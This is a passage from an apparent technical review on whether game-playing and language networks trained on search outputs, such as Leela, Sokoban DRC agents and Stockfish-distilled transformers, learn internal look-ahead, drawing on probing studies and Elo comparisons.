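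The forgotten puzzles most likely never occurred in training, so the loss never penalised the network for missing them. In the positions that did, strongly discounting risky moves presumably helped more often than not. The network can therefore have a low training loss and still imitate the search poorly in other positions, even though the search would label them clearly and correctly.

Leela seems to have carried over only part of what it learned to these unfamiliar positions. The links between later moves and the first move still work, but they get too little weight against the preference for safety, a balance that training tuned on other positions. Adding more sacrifices of this kind to the training data would probably correct many of the misses, but KataGo's results with rings suggest that similar gaps could remain.

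### What the rival accounts can take from this

The mechanism also operates in positions where Leela plays the wrong move, which supports the view that the network looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues had selected positions that Leela solves, so their findings may have depended on its success. A wrong move now looks like weaker evidence that look-ahead is absent. This affects how to interpret the test on composed chess problems, where the network's failures and low predicted winning chances seemed to show that it had not calculated.

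The value head's behaviour weakens that argument further. On forgotten puzzles, its average predicted winning chance was 21.6 per cent. Sandmann and colleagues also evaluated the position after each legal move and averaged the results, weighting each by the policy's probability for that move, and got 23.0 per cent. The value output therefore behaves roughly like an average over the moves the policy might play rather than the value of the best one. A network could give a mating move the highest probability, at 40 per cent, and still output a modest winning chance because its other likely moves lose. However, this would not easily explain why the predicted chance fell to about zero on solved problems when White was far behind in material.

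These positions also give some support to the pattern account. A network that compared the results of several lines would be unlikely to let general caution outweigh a forced win, especially when its own value head usually rates the position as winning one move later. The positions are therefore stronger evidence against internal search than against look-ahead along a single line. The tests on forgotten puzzles are the same as the original ones, so they have the same ambiguity. If the L12H12 link belongs to a detailed multi-move pattern, the study has found one learned pattern outweighing another.

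How the override works is still unknown, which limits what either side can claim. Sandmann and colleagues have not identified the circuit responsible, but the last layer's feed-forward part, which processes each square separately, produces an unusually large output and may be a good place to look. Their safety features are formulas written for another program and use only the position after one move, so the network may be using something different. The override may even involve look-ahead, for example if the network anticipates the opponent's attack.

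The causal tests also cover only one network. Four other Leela networks of various sizes forget puzzles too, but nobody has shown that they do so for the same reason. Sandmann and colleagues cite similar results in language models, where researchers could read the correct answer from intermediate layers even though misleading examples in the prompt changed the final output. Those models, like Leela's policy without its tree search, have no outside procedure to recover the answer.

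## Whether search-made training targets cause the look-ahead

Leela learned to match the visit counts of a tree search, and it seems to look ahead in some positions. But training on visit counts may not be why it looks ahead. Looking ahead may be useful in chess whatever the training signal, in which case a network never trained on search results might also learn to do it.

Suppose two networks started from the same parameters and trained on the same Nim positions, one with labels from minimax and the other with the same labels calculated from the nim-sum. They would end up identical. So a search can affect what a network learns only through the content of its labels. This leaves the questions of whether networks learn to look ahead from signals that contain no search results, and whether labels from a deeper search produce more look-ahead. There is far more evidence on the first question,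 and the best of it comes from the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Sokoban without a search

In Sokoban, the player walks through a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level impossible to solve. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an 8 by 8 playing area.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on the game using model-free reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards alone, without using a simulator or imitating a search. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 point for removing a box from a target and a small amount for every step.

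Like AlphaZero's network, this one outputs a policy and a value, but training adjusts the policy differently. After the agent acts, training compares the reward that followed with the value the network had predicted. If the reward was higher by an amount d, the raw scores of the actions change in proportion to

d · (1 − p) for the action taken, and −d · p for every other action

where p is the action's own probability. Take the invented position again, in which the network gave moves A, B and C 40, 40 and 20 per cent. If the agent plays A and does 0.5 better than predicted, the three scores change by +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. This is exactly the step that the visit-count label of 70/20/10 produced. But the label supplied that information in one go, whereas the reward depends on which action the agent happened to try and on everything it did afterwards. Reward training needs many attempts to average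 out this noise.

The network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC, stores its internal state as grids that match the board. Each layer updates a square mainly from that square and its neighbours. The most studied version runs a sequence of three layers three times before each action. The network is also recurrent, so it carries its internal state from one action to the next. This means a DRC can continue working on an unfinished plan, whereas Leela's network starts afresh in every position.

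After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99 per cent of the test levels. A large ResNet, a convolutional network without recurrence, solved 96 per cent. Networks with planning built into their design did worse. One that simulates future steps solved 84 per cent, and one structured like a search tree solved 57 per cent.

Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. They doubted that a definition of planning should exclude a network trained to emulate a planner almost perfectly. In one test, they checked whether the agent could use extra time by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept computing. This improved the DRC's performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent, while a recurrent network without the grid layout gained nothing. A fixed table of responses could not benefit from extra time, but a heuristic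 that takes several rounds to settle might, so this test alone does not show that the DRC plans.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the activations of a DRC agent that solves 97.3 per cent of unseen levels. They guessed that the agent might represent its plan as a direction for each square. One of their probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off a given square, with "never" as a fifth option. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square and had 160 parameters, too few to work out a route itself. Both did far better than similar probes that received the board instead of the network's activations.

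The researchers also trained probes to predict the action the agent would take one to ten steps later. These did only slightly better than probes using the board, so the network seems to store a map of routes rather than a list of actions.

To test whether the agent uses the map, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They altered its activations so that the map showed "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, when they changed its own path, and in 56 to 81 per cent when they changed the path of a box. Random changes of similar size succeeded in at most 34 per cent.

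Those levels were simple, but Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on hard ones. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's behaviour accordingly in 49.3 per cent of cases. Some failures occurred because the new direction would have trapped the box. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when the researchers counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. Changing the agent's own planned path had much less effect, so the plan for the boxes seems to guide the agent's movements on hard levels.

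These probes also show that the plan becomes longer and more accurate during extra thinking time, and the agent stops pushing its first box onto a target too early, a characteristic mistake that blocks the rest of the level. Sometimes the agent gains time on its own by walking in circles before it commits itself, and its plan changes 60 per cent faster while it circles than at other times. Bush and colleagues found that the ability to use extra time developed alongside the map. Among versions of their agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training, those with more accurate maps gained more from standing still.

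### How the network builds a route

Nobody has yet worked out the algorithm behind Leela's look-ahead, but researchers have worked out much of the DRC's. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the 96 grids, or channels, in the network's hidden state and found that 59 hold parts of the plan. One kind, for instance, is active on squares from which a box will move right. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 plan channels chosen at random.

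The network builds a route as follows:

1. It marks a few squares around the boxes, the agent and the targets with possible directions.
2. Small filters, which are the same everywhere on the board, extend these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour going straight over turning.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. The same filters carry these back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route form.
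4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, the more active direction suppresses the other.

The researchers demonstrated the fourth step on a level with two equally good routes for one box. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon shut down the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the channels for the two directions, both routes stayed active.

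By the definitions used for chess, this is a simple form of internal search, because the network represents two continuations and compares them to choose one. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search. They found no sign of two plans at once and no representation of how good each plan was. The newer study does find simultaneous plans, but the comparison is still quite crude, because a route's activation does not reflect its length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the marks from the box and the target meet sooner along it, and the researchers made it take the longer one.

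These filters are hard to explain as stored patterns. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, including the outer walls, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after the researchers strengthened the filters by a factor of 1.4. Four other networks trained from different random starting points had similar mechanisms. This is clearer evidence of a learned look-ahead algorithm than anyone has found in Leela, and it comes from a network that never trained on the output of a search. Search-made targets are therefore not necessary for look-ahead, although they could still have produced it in Leela.

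### Recurrence and the layout of the task

The DRC differs from Leela in both architecture and training signal. To see how much recurrence matters, Bush and colleagues repeated their tests on three other reward-trained networks. One had nine layers, ran each once before acting, and solved 94.2 per cent of unseen levels. Another ran a single layer nine times and solved 84.9 per cent. Both had readable maps that the researchers could use to steer the agent.

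The third was a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers and no recurrence, which makes it the closest of the three to a chess policy network. The probes for box routes became more accurate until about the tenth block, and those for the agent's own path until about the sixteenth. This would fit a network that first computes where the boxes should go and then how the agent can get behind them. Bush and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. In two of the four examples they show, the ResNet had no successful plan by the tenth block. Steering also worked very well at the first block, where the probes were less accurate, and Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a rough plan there and refines it later.

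A network can apparently form a plan in a single forward pass, although recurrence lets it continue an unfinished plan at the next step. Recurrence alone was not enough, since the recurrent network without the grid layout solved only 74 per cent of levels.

The layout probably helps because Sokoban's rules are local. A box moves to a neighbouring square, so a small filter can represent a push, and applying it repeatedly traces a route. Sokoban also has no opponent. In chess, a rook can cross the whole board in one move, and a plan fails if the other side has a good reply. The tree-climbing transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied also relied on the structure of its task. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man, but that game also takes place on a walled grid, and they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

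Zhou and Riis trained networks on search-made targets for Nim, a game poorly suited to those networks. The networks learned neither the nim-sum nor a reliable look-ahead. Search-made targets are therefore not sufficient to produce reliable look-ahead either, at least when a weak network guides the search and many of the targets are wrong.

### Records of games and text

Language models offer a different comparison because they learn mainly by predicting the next token in a text. In 2024, Adam Karvonen studied a language model trained on transcripts of chess games and found that probes could read the position of the pieces from its activations. This shows that a model can learn to track a board it is never shown, but the probes read the current position, not future moves.

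Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is more relevant to look-ahead. It found that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhyme words before it starts the second line of a rhyming couplet. Changing that representation changes the line it writes. This fits the definition of internal look-ahead, since a later word influences the choice of earlier ones. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that the study's explanations apply only to the prompts it examined, whereas their analysis of the DRC's weights applies to every input.

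The people who wrote the training text often chose their rhymes in advance, so the text contains the results of human planning even though no program searched for rhymes to label it. The Sokoban agents are a cleaner test because they had no examples to copy.

### Experts without a tree

If tree search has some special effect on the network that imitates it, changing the type of search should change what the network learns. Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Gradient Search*, replaced the tree search in expert iteration with a method that plays out possible continuations but stores no tree. It makes a temporary copy of the policy network and uses it to simulate moves from the current position. The value network then scores the position at the end of each simulation, and the program updates the copy:

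θ ← θ + α · V(s_L) · Σ ∇ log π(a_i | s_i)

θ is the copy's parameters, α is the step size, and V(s_L) is the score of the final position, between −1 and 1. The sum runs over the moves in the simulation, and each gradient ∇ log π is the direction of parameter change that makes that move more likely. As a result, moves that lead to good positions become more common in later simulations, and moves that lead to bad ones become rarer. This is much the same rule that trained the Sokoban agents, applied to simulated continuations of a single game. The search stores its results in the copy's parameters rather than in a tree.

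The researchers trained three Hex programs on a 9 by 9 board. One used tree search as its expert, one used policy gradient search, and the third used plain simulations, which do not improve as the search goes on. All three experts gave the network the same form of label, the share of simulations that began with each move. When the networks played without search, the one taught by tree search was the strongest, followed by the one taught by policy gradient search. Using its own search, the policy gradient program beat MoHex 2.0 375 games to 273, while the program taught by plain simulations lost 540 to 108.

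Expert iteration can therefore produce a strong player without a search tree. But the differences between the networks are weak evidence about the effect of the tree itself, because tree search was also the stronger expert and each round of training builds on the last. The step size for policy gradient search was also poorly tuned, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Anthony and colleagues measured only playing strength, so their results don't show whether the three networks differ in how much they look ahead.

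### Varying the teacher's thinking time

A more direct test would change only how long the teacher searches. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) report a small experiment of this kind in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They trained chess transformers to predict the winning chances that the engine Stockfish 16 calculates for each legal move. For this experiment, they had Stockfish label positions from a million games under four different time limits, then trained a 9-million-parameter network on each set of labels.

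| Stockfish's time per move | Puzzles solved | Best move found in test positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 84.0% | 62.2% |
| 0.1 seconds | 85.4% | 62.5% |
| 0.2 seconds | 84.3% | 62.6% |
| 0.5 seconds | 83.3% | 63.0% |

Giving the search ten times as long to produce the training labels made no clear difference to the networks' scores. Each network was tested on a thousand puzzles, so its puzzle score has a standard error of a little over one percentage point. Scores on the test positions rise slightly with more search time, but Ruoss and colleagues compared each network with labels made under the same time limit as its training labels, so these scores are not strictly comparable.

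The depth of the teacher's search may still matter. Even with 0.05 seconds per move, Stockfish rates almost 700 Elo above a network of this size trained on ten times as many games. All four sets of labels therefore came from a strong search, and the network was probably too weak to benefit from better labels. No network was trained on labels from a very shallow search. The experiment also measured only accuracy, so the networks could have used different algorithms to reach similar scores.

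### A controlled experiment

The Sokoban work contains part of a better experiment. Guez and colleagues trained the same two DRC architectures on rewards and, separately, to imitate an expert policy. The larger network generalised better in both cases. But they reported only how well the imitators predicted the expert's actions, and the later studies of plans examined reward-trained networks. Running the Sokoban probes and interventions on both types of network would show whether imitation leads to the same kind of map.

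For chess, an experiment could use one architecture and one set of positions, and vary only the labels:

1. Train several copies of a Leela-style transformer for each set of labels, using the same positions in the same order and the same few random starting points.
2. Label the positions with minimax searches that look one, three, five and seven moves ahead, where a move is one player's turn. All of them should score the final positions with the same simple formula, such as a count of material. A trained value network would be a poor choice, because its scores might already reflect later moves.
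3. Train a further group on game results alone, with no search in the loop.
4. Apply the patching, attention and probe tests to every network on the same puzzles, including those it gets wrong. If each network were tested only on puzzles that it solves, the stronger ones would face a different set.

If the depth of the labels matters, patching the third move's square should have little effect on the one-move networks and a clear effect on the three-move networks. Patching the fifth move's square should begin to have an effect in the five-move networks. If the networks trained on game results show the same effects, then learning to play chess is enough to produce look-ahead, and search-made targets at most make look-ahead more efficient to learn.

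The one-move networks would also provide a check on the tests. Their labels never depend on a third move, so a strong effect from that move's square would suggest that patching picks up something else, such as threats already on the board. This check would not distinguish look-ahead from multi-move patterns in the other groups. To do that, the researchers could remove every position with a particular kind of defence from the training data, then test whether the networks take that defence into account.

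Deeper searches would usually produce better labels and stronger networks, which makes any difference between the groups harder to interpret. To control for this, researchers could save each network at many points during training and compare versions that solve the same share of puzzles. They could also compare networks that match their own labels equally well, since labels from a seven-move search may be harder to learn.

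## How much playing strength survives without the search

Examining a network's internals takes a lot of work, and researchers have done it for only a few networks. Playing strength is a cruder measure but much easier to obtain. If a network played as well in one forward pass as the search that taught it, it would have absorbed everything in the search that matters for winning, by whatever method. If it plays worse, the difference shows how much it failed to absorb. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues' first networks roughly matched a weak search. Networks have fallen much further short of the stronger searches used in chess and Go.

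### A network taught by Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues' main experiment tested how much of Stockfish's search a transformer can absorb. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken a single copy of the engine about 24 years. The network receives a position and one move, and predicts which of 128 equal ranges the winning chance falls into. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest expected value.

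The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level on that site. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. One possible reason is that programs exploit occasional tactical blunders more reliably than people do. Only 14.7 per cent of the positions in the test games and 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions also occurred in training, so the network had not simply memorised positions.

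The player still used some search, however. In overwhelmingly winning positions, many moves have a predicted value close to 100 per cent, and the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. When its five best moves all scored above 99 per cent, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish confirm the scores and choose among the moves. Without this help, the network would presumably have failed to win some of these games.

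In a tournament, each pair of players played 400 games. AlphaZero and a Leela network each took part in three versions. One played the policy network's top move, another evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the move with the best evaluation, and the third ran a tree search with 400 simulations.

| Network | Top policy move | Best value after one move | With search | Expected score against the search |
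|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | – | 2299 | 2711 (Stockfish, the teacher) | 9% |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 | 2% (policy), 6% (value) |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 | 4% (policy), 7% (value) |

The last column uses the standard Elo formula. If a player's rating is D points below its opponent's, its expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. The 270-million-parameter network is 412 points below its teacher, so E = 1 / (1 + 10^1.03) ≈ 1/11.7, or about 9 per cent. Stockfish was also a stronger player when it could divide its time freely. With 1.5 seconds for the whole position, roughly what the labelling method takes on average, it had a rating of 2935.

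The gap was far larger in Go. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues reported an Elo rating of 5,185 for the full system and 3,055 for its network without search. The network alone was nearly as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui. Against the full system, the Elo formula predicts that it would score about one point in every 200,000 games. That figure is too extreme to take literally, but the search clearly contributed a great deal that the network had not absorbed.

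### One step of search outside the network

The 2299 rating belongs to a player that needs about 30 forward passes per move, because a chess position has about 30 legal moves and the player compares the results for all of them. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes value-only players as emulating a search of depth one. This search is very small, but it is explicit, because a program outside the network generates the candidate moves and picks the best. Only the policy column in the table measures playing strength from a single pass.

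Choosing moves by comparing the value head's evaluations after each one adds 215 points to AlphaZero's policy and 126 to Leela's, between a fifth and a third of what the full search adds. This step would add very little if the policy already compared the consequences of every move as accurately as the value head can evaluate them. The result is therefore consistent with the forgotten puzzles, in which Leela's value head usually rated the right move highest and its policy did not. However, the value-only player also uses more computation, because it runs the whole network again after each move.

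Ruoss and colleagues also trained single-pass players with 9 million parameters, comparing three training targets: the value of each move, the value of the position, and the move Stockfish preferred. Training on the preferred move is called behavioural cloning. The table gives each player's rating relative to the player trained by behavioural cloning.

| Target | Labels from the same 1 million games | Same number of labels (40 million) |
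|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's preferred move | 0 | 0 |

A set of games provides about 30 times as many move values as positions, which is why predicting move values did best in the first column. With equal numbers of labels, the two value targets performed equally well and were still about 250 points ahead of cloning. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that cloning did worse because its label records only the best move, and that training on a full distribution over moves would largely close the gap. The Hex experiments support this explanation, though the difference there was only about 50 points. But the cloned player is also the only one of the three that doesn't compare moves outside the network. This comparison added 126 points for Leela and 215 for AlphaZero, so it could account for much of the 250-point gap.

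### More layers

Ruoss and colleagues suggest that a transformer might spread the repeated steps of a search across its layers, in which case a deeper network could search further. They tested networks with 2 to 32 layers, making the deeper ones narrower to keep the number of parameters the same.

| Layers | Puzzles solved | Best move found in test positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
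| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

The four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, which suggests that training went badly in at least one case. The differences among the three deepest networks are within the margin of error.

If these networks had learned a layer-by-layer procedure like that of Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing transformer, the 32-layer network should have solved more puzzles than the 16-layer one. It didn't, but this is only weak evidence against such a procedure, because the deepest network was also the narrowest and so had less room to represent several continuations at once. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the networks learned a shorter look-ahead that fits into eight layers.

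### Which Leela network played

Ruoss and colleagues describe the Leela network in their tournament as convolutional, with 768 filters and 15 blocks, and identify it as the large T82 network from Leela's website. Jenner and colleagues also used a network called T82, but they describe it as a transformer. Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* lists the large T82 network as T82-768x15x24h, the name Jenner and colleagues give. The "24h" refers to its 24 attention heads, which convolutional networks of AlphaZero's type don't have. Ruoss and colleagues may have made the mistake because the website lists the network's dimensions under "Filters" and "Blocks", terms that come from convolutional networks.

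The ratings also suggest that the T82 network was a transformer. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested a convolutional Leela network with 195 million parameters in a tournament anchored to the same 2299 rating. The convolutional network's policy reached only 2096, nearly 200 points below the T82 policy.

So the T82 ratings almost certainly belong to the network in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead, or to another saved version of it. They had retrained theirs slightly to work without previous positions. Even with any look-ahead it performs, the network's policy alone would score only about 4 per cent against a 400-simulation search guided by the same network.

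### Newer networks

The Chessformer study also describes a more recent Leela transformer with 191 million parameters. Monroe and colleagues trained it on games in which a 100-million-parameter transformer had searched 600 nodes per move. Its policy is rated 2374 ± 37. With a single pass, it therefore plays at least about as well as the 270-million-parameter network does with a pass for every legal move, using less than a fiftieth of the computation. Choosing moves by value instead of policy raises the new network's rating to 2466.

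The study does not rate the network's teacher on this scale. But the teacher was about the same size as T82, had a newer design and searched more positions, so it was probably at least as strong as T82 with 400 simulations. If so, the new policy is at least about 480 points weaker than its teacher and would score no more than about 6 per cent against it. These estimates are rough because the figures come from separate tournaments.

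A better network also strengthens the search that uses it. Replacing the older convolutional network in the full Leela engine with the new transformer raised the engine's strength by more than 100 Elo at each of three time limits. The best programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela from an engine rating list in April 2026. That list uses a different scale, so its ratings can't be compared directly with 2374.

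In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) tested one network with a wide range of search budgets. The network has only 6.32 million parameters and was trained in two and a half days through AlphaZero-style self-play. Braun rated it in matches against Stockfish 13, limited to searching a fixed number of positions.

| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
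| None (policy only) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The searches that produced the network's training targets used between 300 and 600 visits, so the final teacher's strength must be between the second and third rows. The policy is at least 800 points weaker than the teacher and would score 1 per cent or less against it. A network this small may lack the capacity for much of what the search finds. For this network, the first hundred simulations also add more strength than the next hundred thousand do from the third row onwards, and those first hundred are the closest to what a network might manage internally.

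Ratings like these also depend on the opponents. Ruoss and colleagues rated their 270-million-parameter network 40 points above their 136-million-parameter one. *CHSM8* (2026), which introduces a chess transformer that follows written instructions about style, rates both against Stockfish and puts the smaller one ahead, 2584 to 2505. It also reports that two of its own models, rated about 1900, beat a rival that used search and was rated 2001. Differences in opponents can't explain gaps of several hundred points, but gaps of 50 or 100 points between separate studies mean little.

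### Whether the training target is to blame

A policy network trained on visit counts might play poorly without search because it wasn't trained to play that way. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) identifies two problems. Visit shares only approximately indicate which move is most likely to win when no search follows. The training games also come from a player that searches, while a network playing alone makes different mistakes and reaches different positions.

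To correct both, Miłosz and colleagues had the 191-million-parameter Leela transformer play against itself without search, rewarding it for good results and penalising it for dropping moves that the original network rated as promising. After 2,000 training steps, the share of puzzles it solved had risen from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent. The best version gained about 17 Elo (±8), though they warn that picking the best of many settings probably exaggerates this gain. Longer training might achieve more, but so far there is little sign that the mismatch explains a gap of several hundred points.

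The tests on forced mates show the limits of a single pass more clearly. In these tests, a puzzle counted as solved only if the original network's top choice kept the forced mate at every move.

| Forced mate in | Puzzles solved | Ratio to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% | – |
| 2 moves | 98.8% | 0.99 |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | 0.94 |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 0.83 |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | 0.75 |

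A longer mate requires more correct moves, so accuracy would fall even if every move were equally hard to find. The last column roughly corrects for this by estimating how often the network finds the first move. After a correct first move in a mate in five, a mate in four remains. If that position is about as hard as those in the mate-in-four set, the network finds the first move about 75 per cent of the time. By this estimate, the first move becomes harder to find as the mate gets longer.

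The trend was the opposite in p.b.'s test on composed problems. p.b. suggested that this was due to the way people compose short problems, and the result on Lichess puzzles supports that explanation. Longer mates would be harder to find if the network had a limited look-ahead, but also if it relied on stored patterns and longer combinations were rarer in training.

### Training in place of search

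More training can reduce how much search a program needs. Andy Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Hex boards of different sizes. He found that a program trained with ten times as much computation could reach the same strength with about one fifteenth of the computation during play. This trade-off held until the program was searching only a single node.

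Braun's experiments with smaller networks show a similar trade-off between network size and search. He trained a network with 474,069 parameters on search results from a model 13 times its size. With 64 simulations each, the small network was 291 Elo weaker, and it needed 850 simulations to match the larger model at 64. More search could therefore make up for what the small network had failed to learn. But when both networks searched more, another small network's deficit grew from 176 Elo at 25 simulations each to 258 at 250, because the stronger network gained more from the additional search.

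In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues studied where planning helps MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the environment, on tasks that included control problems and Go. Planning was most useful during training, when it supplied better targets and experience to learn from. Shallow searches were often as good as more elaborate ones, except in the tasks that demanded the most reasoning. So the large gaps in chess and Go may not be typical. In many tasks, a network can learn most of what search provides because there is little need to look far ahead.

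### What playing strength can show

Leela's policy loses heavily to a 400-simulation search, so it cannot be carrying out anything equivalent in a single pass. However, the rating does not show what is missing. The network might look ahead along too few lines, stop too early, misjudge the positions it reaches, or not look ahead at all in most positions.

A small gap would not prove that a network searches internally either, since even perfect play can be possible without look-ahead, as it is in Nim. In chess, Leela's value-only player was 52 Elo points below AlphaZero with 400 simulations, which gives it an expected score of 43 per cent. Leela had a larger and more recent network, so better evaluations may have replaced most of what AlphaZero gained by searching. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn an approximation of Stockfish's algorithm. Their evidence supports this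 only if "algorithm" means the values that the search produces, because they did not examine how the network computes them.

Testing the same network on unfamiliar positions can reveal more than its overall rating. The 9-million-parameter network was rated 2054 against programs in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces on each side's back row. The pieces move as usual, so general look-ahead should still have worked. The drop suggests that much of this small network's strength depended on familiar arrangements, although unfamiliar positions could also have made its evaluations less reliable.

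Two networks with similar ratings can also have quite different abilities. The 270-million-parameter network and Leela's policy are rated only 7 points apart, but the first solved 95.4 per cent of the tournament study's puzzles and the second 88.6 per cent. Miłosz and colleagues found a more extreme case when they trained a copy of the newer Leela network on puzzles alone. Its accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent overall, and from 60.0 to 68.0 per cent on the hardest puzzles, but its rating fell by about 258 Elo. If look-ahead matters mainly in tactical positions, a network could improve at it and still play worse chess.

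## Whether language models absorb search or write it out

A chess network must choose a move in one forward pass, and Leela's policy plays far worse than the search it was trained to imitate. Language models can get around this limit because they run a forward pass for each token they write (a word, number or fragment of a word) and can read everything they have written so far. A model can write down a candidate step, work out where it leads, reject it and try another, until it reaches its length limit.

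Researchers can therefore train a language model on the search itself as well as on its results, and compare the two. Success with a written search shows that a model can take the next step when it can read the earlier ones, but it is not evidence of internal search in the sense used for Leela. A model that had absorbed the search would have to choose well without writing any of it.

### Three labels for one problem

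In the number game Countdown, the player combines a set of numbers by arithmetic, using each once, to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example in which a program searches for a way to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The program searches depth first, following one choice to the end before trying another. It begins with 2 × 5, which gives 10 but leaves the 3 unused. Adding the 3 gives 13 and subtracting it gives 7, so the program goes back to the start and tries 2 × 3. That also fails, so it tries 2 + 3, which succeeds.

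A network could learn this problem from three different labels:

| Label | What the network must write |
|---|---|
| Answer | 2 + 3 |
| Optimal path | 2 + 3 = 5, then 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Search trace | 2 × 5 = 10, leaving 3 and 10. 3 + 10 = 13, no. 10 − 3 = 7, no. Back to the start. 2 × 3 = 6, leaving 5 and 6. 5 + 6 = 11, no. 6 − 5 = 1, no. Back to the start. 2 + 3 = 5, leaving 5 and 5. 5 + 5 = 10, solved. |

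The answer label corresponds to the chosen move in chess. Three numbers form three pairs with four possible operations each, so there are twelve possible first steps. A network trained on answers must pick a good one straight away (2 + 5 and 3 + 5 would also work), and its label doesn't show why 2 × 5 is a mistake. A network trained on traces only loses time if it begins with 2 × 5, because it finds the failure a few lines later.

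A model trained on optimal paths also writes several tokens, but it must output the first step before it has written out any search. Choosing that step is close to choosing in a single forward pass, so path-trained models give some evidence about what a network can do without a written search.

### Paths and traces in Countdown

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, compared training on paths with training on traces, using Countdown problems with four numbers. They wrote twelve simple search programs and ran them on 500,000 problems, then trained a 250-million-parameter language model from scratch on the traces and an identical one on the optimal paths for the same problems. The programs solved only about 57 per cent of the problems, so the trace model's training data contained 285,000 solutions, compared with 500,000 for the path model. The trace model still solved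 51.27 per cent of new problems, while the path model solved 25.73 per cent.

The comparison favors the trace model, because a problem counted as solved if a correct path appeared anywhere in the model's output. The trace model could try many combinations in one response, while the path model had a single attempt. The result shows that writing out a search beats guessing a path, but not that training on traces improved the network's choices within a forward pass.

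The path model solved a quarter of the problems in one attempt, which is probably far better than chance. Four numbers allow 24 first steps, 12 second steps and 4 last steps, or 1,152 sequences, though many problems must have several solutions. The network must have learned something about which first steps lead to the target. This could be look-ahead, or it could be associations, such as a preference for multiplying two numbers whose product is close to the target. Gandhi and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, so their results fit either explanation.

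The trace model also did part of its work outside the text. Its traces recorded which states the search visited but not the scores that the programs used to choose the next state, so the model had to make those choices in its forward passes. Its searches only partly matched those of any one program. On a measure of overlap in the states visited, where 1 means complete overlap, it scored 0.57 with the most similar program and 0.27 with the least similar. Gandhi and colleagues then trained it further on its own successful traces, a form of expert iteration, and separately with a reinforcement-learning method. The improved models solved 36 per cent of the problems on which the search programs had failed, including some that none of the twelve programs could solve.

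### Carrying out the procedure in a maze

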